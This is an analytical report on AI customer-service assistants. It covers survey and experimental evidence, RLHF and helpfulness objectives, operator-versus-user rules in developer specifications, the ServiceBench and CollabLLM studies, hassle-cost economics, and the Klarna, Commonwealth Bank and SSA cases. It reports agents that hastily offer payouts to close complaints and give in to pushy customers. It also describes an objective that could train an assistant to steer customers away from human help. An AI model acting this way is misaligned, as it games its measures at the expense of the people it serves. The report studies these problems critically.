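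The result may not extend to a machine that makes the final decision. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, cites two studies in which applicants viewed an organisation more favourably when a manager reviewed an AI's rejection. The Philippine applicants were also unusually positive about AI, and most expected it to benefit themselves and society. After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company, though the study's paper states that the company had no role in the analysis.

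### What customers tell pollsters

Companies often rely on polls because most people have never taken part in such an experiment. In one of the larger recent polls, a Gartner (2026) customer survey conducted in February and March, 87% considered access to a human essential, and 50% said that AI made their dealings with companies easier. At least 37% therefore held both views, so wanting access to a human doesn't necessarily mean opposing automation.

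Many people, then, want a human worker available in case the AI gets stuck. When Gartner asked customers who were unwilling to use AI what might change their minds, the most common answer was the ability to switch to a person. Customers may want that option every time, even if they rarely need it.

Customers also take service problems to outside tools such as ChatGPT, and Gartner found that this use had nearly doubled in a year. Only 7% of customers had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their most recent service interaction. If about three times as many customers used outside tools, that would be roughly a fifth of customers, and most would have used neither.

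A customer might ask ChatGPT instead of the shop because it gives better answers or because she already has it open. She might also want help drafting a complaint or finding out what the law entitles her to, which the shop has little incentive to build into its own chatbot. A survey of use can't separate these reasons, and it doesn't show that the outside tool solved anything. Gartner analyst Eric Keller notes that customers still go to the company when they need to make a transaction or get information about their account.

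The difference between what customers say and what they do is also easy to overinterpret. Gartner reports that 49% would have been willing to use a chatbot in their latest interaction but only 7% used one, and it attributes the difference to bad past experiences. But the question was whether they would have used a chatbot if the company had provided one, so some of the 49% may have had no chatbot to use.

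More generally, stated preferences are weak evidence because people can express them without making any trade-off. A customer can call access to a human essential without saying whether she would wait 20 minutes or pay higher prices for it. People are also poor at predicting their own reactions. Festor and colleagues describe an experiment by Osborne and Bailey in which participants said they would prefer relationship advice from a human, then gave higher ratings to ChatGPT's advice when they didn't know its source. Respondents asked about "chatbots" may also be thinking of a menu-like program that annoyed them years ago.

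Gartner, like Qualtrics and Salesforce, has a commercial interest in its results. It sells research and advice to managers who run customer service, and it used its announcements of these results to promote its services and a conference for those managers. A finding that companies are using AI badly is good for that business. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and people's demand for a human agrees with Wenger's experiments. But small differences between such polls deserve little weight, especially when their questions differ.

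### Does the dislike fade?

Many researchers expect people to get used to AI. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that labelling a reply as AI may matter less to patients as AI replies become common, and Yin's team found a smaller penalty for the label among people who already viewed AI favourably. Yin's comparison does not show that familiarity reduces the penalty, since people who like AI probably also use it more.

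*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* reports an experiment that did vary exposure. Its 52 participants had friendly conversations with an AI for five days and also completed a journaling condition for comparison. They considered the technology more empathic after the conversations, by 0.74 standard deviations, but their trust in it did not increase. Trust is arguably more important than perceived empathy for a bank or a benefits office.

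The labelling experiments so far show no sign that the penalty is shrinking. It was 0.27 standard deviations for the empathy of medical advice in the 2024 paper by Reis and colleagues, and 0.26 for the quality of relationship advice in Festor's second experiment, published in 2026. The two experiments used different texts and questions, so comparing them could miss a modest change in either direction. A better test would repeat one experiment each year with a fresh sample of the same population.

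Familiarity could make people like AI support less. Raveendhran and Foulk found that people rated AI support as more effective partly because it was more empathic than they expected, but warn that those expectations may change with experience. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) also found that readers preferred AI replies, even though the replies followed a template. Regular users might notice the template even if people who receive only one reply don't.

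People have become more comfortable with AI in general, but their use of companies' own chatbots has stayed flat while outside tools have become much more popular. Few customers say they would return after a bad experience, so Keller recommends that companies start with a few types of problem their chatbot reliably solves and add others only once it performs well on those.

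## What do people need that a helpfulness objective leaves out?

Before a company can restrict its chatbot to problems it reliably solves, someone has to decide what counts as solving a problem. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic makes part of that decision long before the company is involved, when it trains the underlying model to be helpful. The training rewards replies that seem helpful to whoever compares them, who usually can't tell whether a reply solved the user's problem.

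### How a model learns to be helpful

A newly built language model only continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two or more replies to the same request, and a human rater picks the better one. From many such comparisons, the developer trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict what raters will choose. The reward model gives each reply a score, and the gap between two scores determines how likely a rater is to prefer reply A to reply B:

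P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A leads by one point. The assistant then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. In some versions, another AI model replaces the human raters. A simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the assistant on the pairs of better and worse replies.

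Suppose a rater compares two replies to the question from the refund case, "Where is my refund?" One politely explains the ten-day policy, and the other asks when the parcel arrived. Many raters would reasonably choose the first because it looks more complete. They don't know that the ten days have already passed, and they will never learn whether the customer got her $80.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of training makes assistants too passive because it mostly rewards one reply at a time. In one example, a user wanted a program that splits a text file into words. One assistant wrote the program immediately, but the program also converted the text to lower case and deleted common words, which the user had not requested. Another first asked what the user wanted. An AI judge that scored each reply for helpfulness rated the finished program higher, even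 though it was wrong. When the researchers instead scored each reply by how the rest of a simulated conversation went, the question scored much higher than the program.

They chose that example to make their point, but they also ran a broader test with questions that other researchers had labelled ambiguous or clear. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, asked for clarification on only 15% of the ambiguous ones. A support assistant that asked as rarely would often answer the most obvious reading of a complaint, as Alibaba's agent did with the customer whose refund was short.

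Developers commonly train assistants on single replies, but the technology doesn't require it. Wu and colleagues cite several earlier methods that reward whole conversations. Those methods don't settle what an assistant should do when the operator and the recipient want different things, so developers handle that with written rules.

### Whose instructions come first

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses the document in training. It defines helpfulness broadly and distinguishes it from "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". Under this definition, Claude should consider what a person is asking for, their deeper goal and the standards they would take for granted. It should also respect their right to make their own decisions and care about their long-term wellbeing.

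By that definition, the shop's assistant was not helpful. The customer asked for information, but her goal was to get the money, and she would have assumed that the assistant would check her order before quoting the general policy. The definition therefore already includes much of what a comparison of single replies can miss.

The constitution also ranks those whose instructions Claude should follow: Anthropic first, then operators, then users, though the order is not strict. Claude should treat an operator roughly as an employee treats a manager, and should follow even unexplained restrictions if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them. Askell and colleagues give the example of an airline that tells its assistant not to discuss the weather, perhaps to avoid seeming to predict delays. If a customer asks about the weather, Claude should say it can't discuss it.

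An operator may limit how Claude helps users but may not turn it against their basic interests. If the operator's and users' goals conflict, Claude should generally follow the operator unless that would mean, for example, harming users, withholding information in a way that damages their interests, or keeping them from help they urgently need. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should by default tell users what it cannot help with, even if it can't explain why, so they can look for help elsewhere. It should also give basic safety information when a life is at risk and never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

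OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), lists three goals: to empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational damage. Because these can conflict, models follow a "chain of command". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the levels of authority, from highest to lowest, as root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override root rules in a conversation, and guidelines are defaults. In customer service, the developer is the operator, and the user is normally the recipient.

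OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI describes as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Operators still direct their applications within limits set by OpenAI, and users direct the work within limits set by operators. The commentator Mowshowitz compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Under the new version, models should also be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are uncertain about. An August update had added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

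There are good reasons to rank operators above users. A bank can't let customers talk its assistant into waiving fees, and few companies would use a model that ignored their policies. *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. An assistant that decided which company rules were unfair would be hard for anyone, including recipients, to rely on.

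Still, the ranking gives recipients fairly little protection. Suppose the shop told its assistant not to discuss fraud checks and not to mention the phone line unless asked. The first instruction has an obvious business reason, and the second might be accepted as a way to keep queues short. Under Anthropic's rules, the assistant would have to tell the customer that it couldn't find out what had happened to her refund. That would be more useful than quoting the policy, because she would know to try something else. But she would still have to find the phone number herself, and the rules don't give the assistant access to the fraud system or the power to release the money.

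The duty to admit failure also depends on the assistant noticing that it has failed. In the refund case, it had an answer and could not tell from the customer's silence that the answer was useless.

The recipient may be someone other than the user. When AI advises a support worker, the worker is the user and the customer is a third party. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be honest and considerate toward third parties, but not to represent their interests. The customer then has to rely on the worker for help.

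Both documents describe intentions. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, so evidence about how assistants actually treat people has to come from other sources.

### Outcome, process and treatment

According to justice theory, which researchers use to study complaints about failed services, people judge how a company handles a complaint in three ways. Distributive justice concerns whether the outcome is fair given what went wrong. Procedural justice concerns the process, such as how much effort it took and whether the company looked into the problem properly. Interactional justice concerns how the company treated the person, including whether anyone listened, explained and apologised.

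In the refund case, the outcome was fair in the end, but the process was poor, and the assistant was polite but careless with the customer.

*Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, 1990) suggests that people value being heard even when it can't change the outcome. In the experiment, students worked on a task toward a goal that the experimenter set. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter decided on the goal, some only after the decision was final, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand judged the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still judged it fairer than those who had no say did. The researchers concluded that people want a say partly to influence the decision and partly for its own sake.

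The students had little at stake, and they rated fairness rather than whether anyone had helped them. Results from real support work suggest that listening sympathetically has limited value on its own. With the empathetic advice tool that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, customers were more pleasant but no more satisfied. Being heard seems to add something to a fair outcome, but there is little evidence that it can replace one.

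In these terms, Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings of Alibaba's agent to its treatment of customers, which fell short of human workers' even though it matched them on the outcome. A survey that asked customers about each kind of justice separately could test this explanation.

### How assistants handle complaints

*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory to build ServiceBench, which tests how AI agents handle complaints. Its 2,500 scenarios fall into 184 categories and cover airlines, hotels, restaurants, retail, and ride-hailing and delivery. The researchers based them on public complaints that customers sent to companies on Twitter, taken from a collection published in 2017. They used AI to fill in missing background, then selected and edited the scenarios by hand.

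An AI model plays each customer. It has the whole story but begins with a short complaint, then reveals more depending on how the agent responds. The agent can apologise, investigate, arrange a remedy, and offer a discretionary goodwill payment of up to $200 for the inconvenience. Another AI model then scores the conversation from 1 to 5 on each kind of justice.

The table shows five of the seven agents, with results averaged across the five industries.

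| Agent | Outcome | Process | Treatment | Customers who accepted a resolution | Average goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.94 | 3.50 | 3.31 | 96% | $48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.00 | 3.40 | 3.54 | 89% | $41 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.43 | 2.93 | 2.94 | 89% | $58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.93 | 2.38 | 2.31 | 76% | $13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.87 | 2.19 | 2.24 | 57% | $39 |

Every agent scored higher for the outcome than for the process or the treatment. The table also shows that a resolution rate can be a poor measure of justice. Customers accepted a resolution from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3-32B equally often, but DeepSeek scored about half a point higher on all three kinds of justice and spent less. With Llama 3.3 70B, three-quarters of customers accepted a resolution even though the process and the treatment both scored below 2.5.

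Agents often offered money before they understood the problem. Qwen3-32B made its first goodwill offer in the opening turn of 92% of conversations, when customers had revealed less than a fifth of the relevant facts. Ng and colleagues see this as a shortcut to closing the complaint. That is fair, but the timing does not explain the differences in quality between agents. DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini both made an offer within two turns in about 80% of conversations, but ranked near opposite ends. Some customers may prefer a quick $40 to a long investigation, if the agent still fixes the original problem.

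Missing information appears to matter more. When the researchers gave agents the customer's full story at the start, scores rose for all three kinds of justice, and the agents replied with more empathy. Agents also did better on complaints with an obvious remedy, such as those about receiving the wrong product, than on those that required investigation or follow-up. Complaints that companies had failed to follow up on lost or delayed baggage had the lowest average score of any category, at 2.50. The stuck refund is similar, because a good answer depends on finding out what happened after an earlier step.

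Agents also tended to wait for information that passive customers never gave, and they gave in too easily to aggressive customers. An assistant with both habits would reward people for being difficult. A recipient who is unsure of her rights or embarrassed about her situation would get less help and is also less likely to complain.

Written procedures helped considerably, without any retraining. The researchers gave four of the models instructions for handling complaints, based on industry examples, and their average justice scores rose by 0.40 to 0.47 points. GPT-5's treatment score rose from 3.17 to 3.86, while the amount of goodwill it offered barely changed. Examples of earlier cases helped less, and giving agents both procedures and examples removed most of the benefit. Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its replies lowered its scores, often because the new version stalled the conversation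 or drifted from what the customer wanted. This fits Wu's argument that a more polished reply is not necessarily more useful.

These results are somewhat circular because in the main test GPT-5 played the customers, judged the conversations and competed as an agent. The researchers repeated the test with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the customer and tried three other judges. The rankings stayed broadly similar, although every judge favoured its own family of models. Three people also scored 200 of the conversations, and GPT-5's scores agreed with theirs about as well as theirs agreed with one another. That agreement makes GPT-5 a reasonable stand-in for someone reading a transcript, but it doesn't show how a person who had actually lost her luggage would feel.

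ServiceBench also has no human agents for comparison, so it can't show whether people would treat these customers better. The tested models are no longer the latest. OpenAI, for example, had released GPT-5.6 Sol by July 2026. The stronger models in the test did much better than the weaker ones, so newer models may well score higher.

### A promise and a payment

τ-bench, an older and better-known test, instead measures whether agents can carry out customers' requests while following company policy. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced it in 2024. The agent talks to a simulated customer and makes changes in a mock company database, and the test then compares the final database with how it should look.

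The CFPB's case of a bank customer whose chat agent promised credit but never opened the dispute shows why both kinds of test are necessary. ServiceBench might score that conversation well because it tells its simulated customers to treat any clear promise as a company commitment, and its agents have no company systems in which to carry out the promise. τ-bench would fail it because the database would contain no dispute.

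τ-bench has the opposite weakness. An agent could make a customer explain her problem three times, ignore her frustration and still pass by issuing the right refund at the end. She would have her money, but she might reasonably say that the service had been poor.

ServiceBench's high outcome scores therefore warrant some caution. They measure whether the agent chose a suitable remedy, and the agents could promise up to $200 that nobody had to pay. Many real assistants can't offer anything, and the rest depend on other parts of the company to deliver what they promise. In practice, the outcome could easily be the weakest of the three.

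### Training for the whole conversation

If poor objectives cause some of these problems, better ones should help, and CollabLLM is a direct attempt to supply them. Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to choose replies that lead to a good conversation overall. For each possible reply, another AI model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The system then scores the result:

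reward = success at the task − penalty for length + score for interactivity

The penalty depends on how much text the user has to read and write. An AI judge scores interactivity, or how engaging the conversation is. The researchers average the reward over several simulated continuations and train the assistant to prefer replies with higher averages. A clarifying question can therefore score well if it leads to a better answer two turns later, even though it solves nothing by itself.

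To test the result on people, the researchers had 201 online workers each write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of three assistants. The assistants were the original Llama model, the same model instructed to ask questions, and CollabLLM. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and people spent 10.4% less time. About 57% of CollabLLM users rated their finished document as very good, compared with 39% of those using the original. Ratings of the original model fell later in the conversation, while CollabLLM's rose.

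Here speed improved along with helpfulness, which the people who received the help judged themselves. The comparison with the second assistant shows that telling a model to ask questions is not enough. People who used that version took longer than those who used CollabLLM, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

CollabLLM did not entirely avoid this problem. One participant objected to repeating information, and in the test with ambiguous and clear questions, it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, compared with 96% for GPT-4o. Someone who has already explained her problem to a menu and a chatbot may lose patience at another unnecessary question. Askell and colleagues likewise list too many clarifying questions on simple tasks as one way an assistant can be annoying.

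The study is also small, with roughly 60 or 70 people per assistant, and writing a blog post differs from getting a refund. A writer can see whether the document is good before she leaves, but a customer may have to wait a week to learn whether the help worked. A simulated conversation also gives the training system no information about whether the payment arrived.

In a second example, Ng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to handle complaints, using 5,125 examples of good handling and 1,018 pairs of better and worse replies. Its average justice score rose from 2.95 to 3.58, slightly above GPT-5's 3.44 on the same scenarios. The share of customers who walked away fell from 21% to 4%, and average goodwill fell from $86 to $45. Some of this improvement may come from fitting the AI judge's scoring, because the researchers used its scores to help select the training examples. Even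 so, a small amount of training had a large effect, which makes it hard to argue that AI will always handle complaints poorly.

Together with the gains from written procedures, these results suggest that better objectives can close much of the gap in process and treatment, but they give less reason to expect the same for outcomes. Nubank's assistants improved after the bank let them track and reissue cards, and training alone could not have given them that permission. Alibaba's agent already followed the company's standard procedures when customers gave it lower ratings, so gains from procedures in a simulation may not carry over to a real service.

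CollabLLM's method also works for whatever goal its designers choose. In the study, success meant achieving what the user wanted, and the length penalty represented the user's time. A shop that wanted to save money could instead define success as ending the chat without involving a human worker, and base the penalty on its own costs. The same training would then produce an assistant that looks several turns ahead for the reply most likely to get the customer to leave without reaching a human worker.

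## Who keeps the time that automation saves?

A shop that trained its assistant to end chats without involving a human worker would save its own time, but its customers could easily spend more of theirs. How much time each side saves or loses depends on what happens to the people the assistant fails to help, and on how many workers the shop keeps for everyone else.

### A thousand contacts

Suppose 1,000 customers contact the shop in a week. Before the shop had an AI assistant, each customer waited two minutes and then talked to a worker for six. The worker then spent a minute on notes. Each contact cost the shop $6, and the workers solved every problem.

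Now everyone spends three minutes with the assistant first. It closes 600 contacts, for a fee of $1 each. Of those 600 people, 450 get what they came for and 150 give up. The other 400 queue for a worker. They wait eleven minutes, because the shop has also cut its staff, and then have the same six-minute conversation.

Containment is 60%, meaning that 60% of contacts end with the assistant. The shop's bill falls from $6,000 to $3,000, with $2,400 going to contacts with workers and $600 to the assistant. Customers spend 1,800 minutes on the contacts that end with the assistant and 8,000 on those that reach a worker, for a total of 9,800 minutes, which is 1,800 more than before.

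| | Before the assistant | It helps all 600 | 150 of the 600 give up | Those 150 phone the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment in the chat | None | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Workers' minutes | 7,000 | 2,800 | 2,800 | 3,850 |
| Shop's saving | None | $3,000 | $3,000 | $2,100 |
| Customers' minutes | 8,000 | 9,800 | 9,800 | 12,350 |
| Problems solved | 1,000 | 1,000 | 850 | 1,000 |
| Customers' minutes per problem solved | 8 | 9.8 | 11.5 | 12.4 |

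Containment and the saving are the same whether or not the assistant helped those 150 people. The shop loses $900 of its saving only if they phone (the last column assumes their calls don't lengthen the queue). So when the assistant fails a customer, the shop spends least if she gives up. If all 150 were due an $80 refund and gave up, the shop would also keep $12,000, four times what it saved on service.

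The 400 customers with harder problems, who need a worker, each spend twelve minutes more than before, while the 600 who deal only with the assistant each spend five minutes less.

With the same assistant, customers could have saved time. If the shop had kept enough workers to hold the wait at two minutes, customers would have spent 6,200 minutes in total, 1,800 fewer than before. At a wait of six and a half minutes, they would have spent the same time as before. Shorter queues mean paying workers who are sometimes idle, so the shop would have had to give up part of its $3,000.

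### Why a company might make complaints hard work

Dukes and Zhu (2019), in *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, use a mathematical model to argue that a company can profit from putting layers of staff between a customer and her money. The first worker she reaches has little authority to pay. To get more, she must take her claim to a manager, and Dukes and Zhu call the extra time and annoyance a hassle cost.

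In a simplified example with invented numbers, 100 customers complain. Of these, 70 have a claim worth $20 and 30 have one worth $80. The first worker can offer at most $10, and reaching a manager takes hassle equivalent to $15. Customers with small claims would get only another $10 from the manager, so they accept the $10. Those with large claims go to the manager and get the full $80. The company pays out $3,100 instead of $3,800, saving $700. Its customers lose that $700 plus $450 worth of hassle, which benefits nobody.

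The layers also deter false claims. *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), the researchers' own summary, gives the example of a retailer that makes customers bring in a laptop to prove it is defective, which stops someone who is lying. Honest customers also benefit if false claims would otherwise push up prices.

The result assumes that the company can limit what its first layer pays out, that customers weigh the hassle against the money they expect to get, and that the company saves more than it loses when annoyed customers take their business elsewhere. The hassle must also be large enough. If avoiding it were worth only $5 to customers in the example, everyone would go on to a manager and the company would save nothing. *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management* (Dukes, 2016) describes an earlier version of the model, in which layers are also profitable only when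 hassle costs are high enough. In that version the company still honours legitimate complaints, and it gives its first layer more authority over expensive products.

The model shows that obstruction can be profitable, but not how common it is. Dukes and Zhu interviewed call-centre managers and examined incentives at more than a dozen companies. One call centre in India barred its first-level workers from giving refunds and told callers who insisted to phone the US headquarters during business hours. However, according to *'Your call is important to us'* (2020), Zhu told the Minnesota Star Tribune that the pair had relied on anecdotes and published reports and had not measured service across industries.

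In an article for The Conversation, the researchers describe chatbots as the new first layer of customer service. They write that some companies use software to judge a caller's anger from her voice, and transfer her only when she seems likely to leave. That would favour people who complain forcefully. The researchers expect older people and some minority groups to receive fewer refunds as a result, though they infer this from differences in how readily people complain, not from refund records.

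Alibaba and Nubank also monitor customers' frustration, so the technology alone reveals little about a company's motives. A company can use it to move customers out of a failing chat or to reserve refunds for those who threaten to leave. The effect depends on what triggers a transfer and what the next worker is allowed to offer.

AI could also weaken the model's result by making complaints less work for customers. In November 2026 Klarna opened a waitlist for a personal assistant that handles tasks such as returns and "takes the admin off your hands" (Klarna, *From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026). If a customer's own software could wait in the queue and repeat her story to each layer of customer service, the hassle might no longer deter her.

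### When customers can leave

Competition makes obstruction riskier. In the invented example, the company saves $10 each time a customer with a $20 claim gives up. If each of these customers would otherwise have brought in $50 of profit over the coming years, the layers lose the company money on them once more than one in five leave. If they have nowhere else to go, the company keeps both the $10 and the future profit. A benefits office is an extreme case because its claimants can't leave.

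Dukes and Zhu therefore expect more layers in markets with little competition, and point out that internet providers, airlines and cable companies attract many of the complaints. They cite United Airlines, which stayed highly profitable and lost no noticeable market share after a 2017 video showed a passenger being dragged off a flight. This is some evidence for their view, but those industries may also attract complaints because their services go wrong in complicated ways.

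Zhu told the University of Minnesota that companies relying on long-term customers should have fewer layers and offer more redress, but would probably charge more to cover the cost. That holds only if customers stay by choice. A customer who stays because moving her account would take a month of paperwork is as captive as one with no other supplier. Competition also works poorly when buyers can't judge the service in advance, and few people test a shop's refund process before buying something.

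### What customers can gain

Automation can help people who previously got no service, such as those who need help at night or speak a language the call centre doesn't cover, because software can answer at any hour, in dozens of languages and without a queue. These people would not appear among the shop's original 1,000 contacts, so an increase in the total time customers spend could partly reflect people getting help for the first time.

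Customers can share in the savings too. A shop that saves $3,000 a week may lower its prices, or may have to if its competitors automate as well. It could also use the money to hire better-trained workers for the 400 harder cases.

An operator also has reasons to solve problems properly. People who come back with the same problem cost it money, as the 150 phone calls did. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive (2025) that customers eventually get fed up with a poor experience and leave. On this view, companies that automate badly will find out and correct themselves. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which both reversed course, offer a partial test.

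### Klarna's partial reversal

Klarna, which lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, launched its AI assistant in early 2024. After a month, it announced that the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In the announcement, reproduced in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, Klarna also claimed that customer satisfaction matched that of human agents, repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and customers resolved their issues in under two minutes instead of eleven. The assistant ran around the clock in 23 markets and more than 35 languages.

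If these figures are accurate, the service saved time for both sides. But some of the fall from eleven minutes to two could be because the assistant took the simpler errands. The drop in repeat enquiries is stronger evidence, though some people may have given up asking.

In May 2025 Klarna returned to hiring people, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that its focus on cost had lowered quality. He also said that customers should always be able to speak to a human. Leggett said customers had complained of generic answers and of an assistant that couldn't handle complicated questions. Yet in its report for the first quarter of 2025, Klarna said there had been "no drop in consumer satisfaction". Both accounts could be true if the assistant did well on the many simple questions and badly on a few hard ones, because an average would hide the failures.

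Klarna kept the assistant, and by November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Customer service and operations still cost $50 million in the third quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. That increase doesn't disprove the saving, because the number of active customers grew by 32% over the same year, to 114 million, and the cost per active customer fell from about 49 cents to 44 cents.

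Fortune (2026) reported that in early 2026 Siemiatkowski expected Klarna's workforce to shrink from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030, without layoffs. In its third-quarter results for 2026, Klarna (2026) reported 122 million active customers, 7% more than a year earlier, and 12% higher revenue. The company is still growing and relies heavily on AI in customer service, though it has backed away from trying to do without people.

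This gives limited support to the argument from competition. Klarna changed course while its customer base was growing quickly, so it wasn't reacting to a mass departure, though management may have acted to prevent one. The slower growth since then could have many causes. Total customer numbers also can't show whether the customers who left were the ones the assistant had failed to help.

### Commonwealth Bank and the 45 jobs

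In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025) quotes a spokesman saying the bank's investment in technology was "making it easier and faster for customers to get help". The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles* reports that the Finance Sector Union, which represents the bank's workers, replied that calls were rising and took the dispute to the workplace tribunal.

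The bank withdrew the cuts in August and apologised to the workers. In a statement quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, it said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. The Market Online's *'Not redundant'* (2025) reported that calls had increased and managers had scrambled to arrange overtime.

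Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls saved a week looks too small to justify the job cuts. At about seven minutes per call, the typical handle time in SQM Group's benchmark, those calls take about 235 hours, or the weekly work of six or seven full-time employees. The bank's calls may be longer, and it may have had other reasons for cutting the jobs. But its contact centre takes about 50,000 calls a day, so the saving is less than 1% of the total, and an ordinary rise in demand could easily cancel it out.

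The bank has since expanded its use of AI with a new platform that handles over two million conversations a month, according to Tarre (2026) in *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI*. A central AI agent sends simple questions to a bot, puts regulated matters such as fraud disputes through a fixed process, and passes customers to a specialist when their language suggests vulnerability. Vulnerability is a better reason to transfer customers than the risk of losing them, provided the software recognises vulnerable people who don't sound distressed. By July the bank was also planning to use the agent outside its retail business, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*.

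According to Tarre, the bank counted about 84.6% of its self-service messaging enquiries in May 2026 as fully resolved without a change of channel. The article doesn't explain how the bank decides that an enquiry is resolved. If the bank counts every enquiry where the customer didn't move to another channel, the figure is close to containment and would include people who gave up, like the 150 in the shop.

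Workers and their union forced the reversal at Commonwealth Bank. They could see the calls coming in and could take the dispute to a tribunal. Customers who waited longer could do neither, so the case is weak evidence that competition protects customers.

### Deliberate obstruction or an unchecked measure?

Neither case shows that a company set out to obstruct its customers. Siemiatkowski's account suggests that Klarna gave too much weight to cost, and Commonwealth Bank admitted to a poor assessment. But both explanations come from the companies, and the same pattern of abandoned contacts could result from a deliberate policy or a dashboard that nobody questioned.

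Comparing contacts that cost the company money with contacts that bring it in can help distinguish a deliberate choice from neglect. If people struggle to get a refund but can buy an upgrade in two minutes, the company knows how to build an easy service and has chosen not to offer it everywhere. If the assistant is equally poor at both, neglect is more likely. The comparison needs care because refunds require fraud checks that sales do not. A refund limit that matches the company's losses from fraud would be easier to defend than barring the first layer of support from giving any refunds.

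The rules for transferring customers would be more direct evidence. A company that escalates the most serious problems first is probably trying to help. If its software gives priority to customers who are likely to leave and holds back captive customers with equally serious problems, the company is behaving as Dukes and Zhu's model predicts. Regulators or courts could ask for these rules, along with the targets that determine managers' bonuses.

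A company's past experiments could also help show whether it made its service obstructive on purpose. Many companies test two versions of a chat on different customers and keep the one that performs better. If a company dropped a version that displayed the phone number because it led to more refunds, the obstruction would be deliberate. If the company recorded only containment, the share of customers who never reach a human agent, the version without the number would still win, but nobody would learn that customers had missed out on refunds. Repeated tests of this kind can make a service obstructive without anyone intending it.

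Ignorance is a weaker excuse when checking is easy. The shop could phone 50 of the 600 customers whose chats its assistant closed, and would expect to find about a dozen who had given up. If adding a phone number to the chat would have helped them and the shop still left the assistant unchanged, it could no longer blame the measure for the problem.

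## How can a public agency report better service while callers go without help?

Unhappy customers can sometimes switch companies, but people who claim a public pension or owe federal tax have only one agency to deal with. Public policy researchers Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan use the term "administrative burden" for what people go through to get a public service. Their 2018 book, *Administrative Burden*, divides it into three types. Learning costs are the effort of finding out what help exists, who qualifies and how to apply. Compliance costs include filling in forms, gathering documents, travelling and waiting. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and a sense of having no control.

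AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* describes how Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in a remote Alaskan town, tried to give the US Social Security Administration (SSA) her new bank details. She repeatedly phoned her local office and the national helpline without reaching a person. She asked for a callback, which she says never came, and the website locked her out because it didn't recognise her middle initial. The field office in Anchorage was a flight or a six-hour ferry trip away. Meanwhile, her old bank account had closed and her payments had stopped. A US senator's office eventually solved the problem.

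Automation can also reduce these burdens. Callers can use the Social Security Administration's automated phone service at any hour to get proof of their benefits or a replacement Medicare card. The agency's website, which used to be down for 29 hours a week, no longer has scheduled downtime. In a 2026 letter to Senator Collins, the agency reported 385 million online transactions from October 2025 to April 2026, 37% more than two years earlier. A completed transaction is better evidence of help than a short phone call, because the person at least finished what they started.

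### What happened to 94 million calls

The Social Security Administration's inspector general audited the national helpline in 2025 after Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the agency's published waiting times. According to the audit report, *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), the line received about 94 million calls in the fiscal year ending in September 2025. Automation handled 35 million and staff handled 33 million. Callers abandoned 23 million, and 3 million got a busy signal.

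The SSA itself caused some of the abandoned calls. If staff can't make all of a day's callbacks, the agency cancels the rest that evening instead of moving them to the next day. It counts these as abandoned, along with calls where the caller hangs up or misses three callback attempts.

The 26 million figure counts unserved calls, so the number of people who went without help may be smaller. Someone who gives up three times and gets through on the fourth attempt adds three calls to the unserved total and one to the served total. One person with one problem can also count as "served" several times.

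The figure for automation is the least certain. Until April 2025 the agency counted each response by the automated system separately, so it counted a caller twice if they asked about a replacement card and then about an office address. The 35 million figure and the 65% increase in callers served that the agency reported for the year may therefore both be too high.

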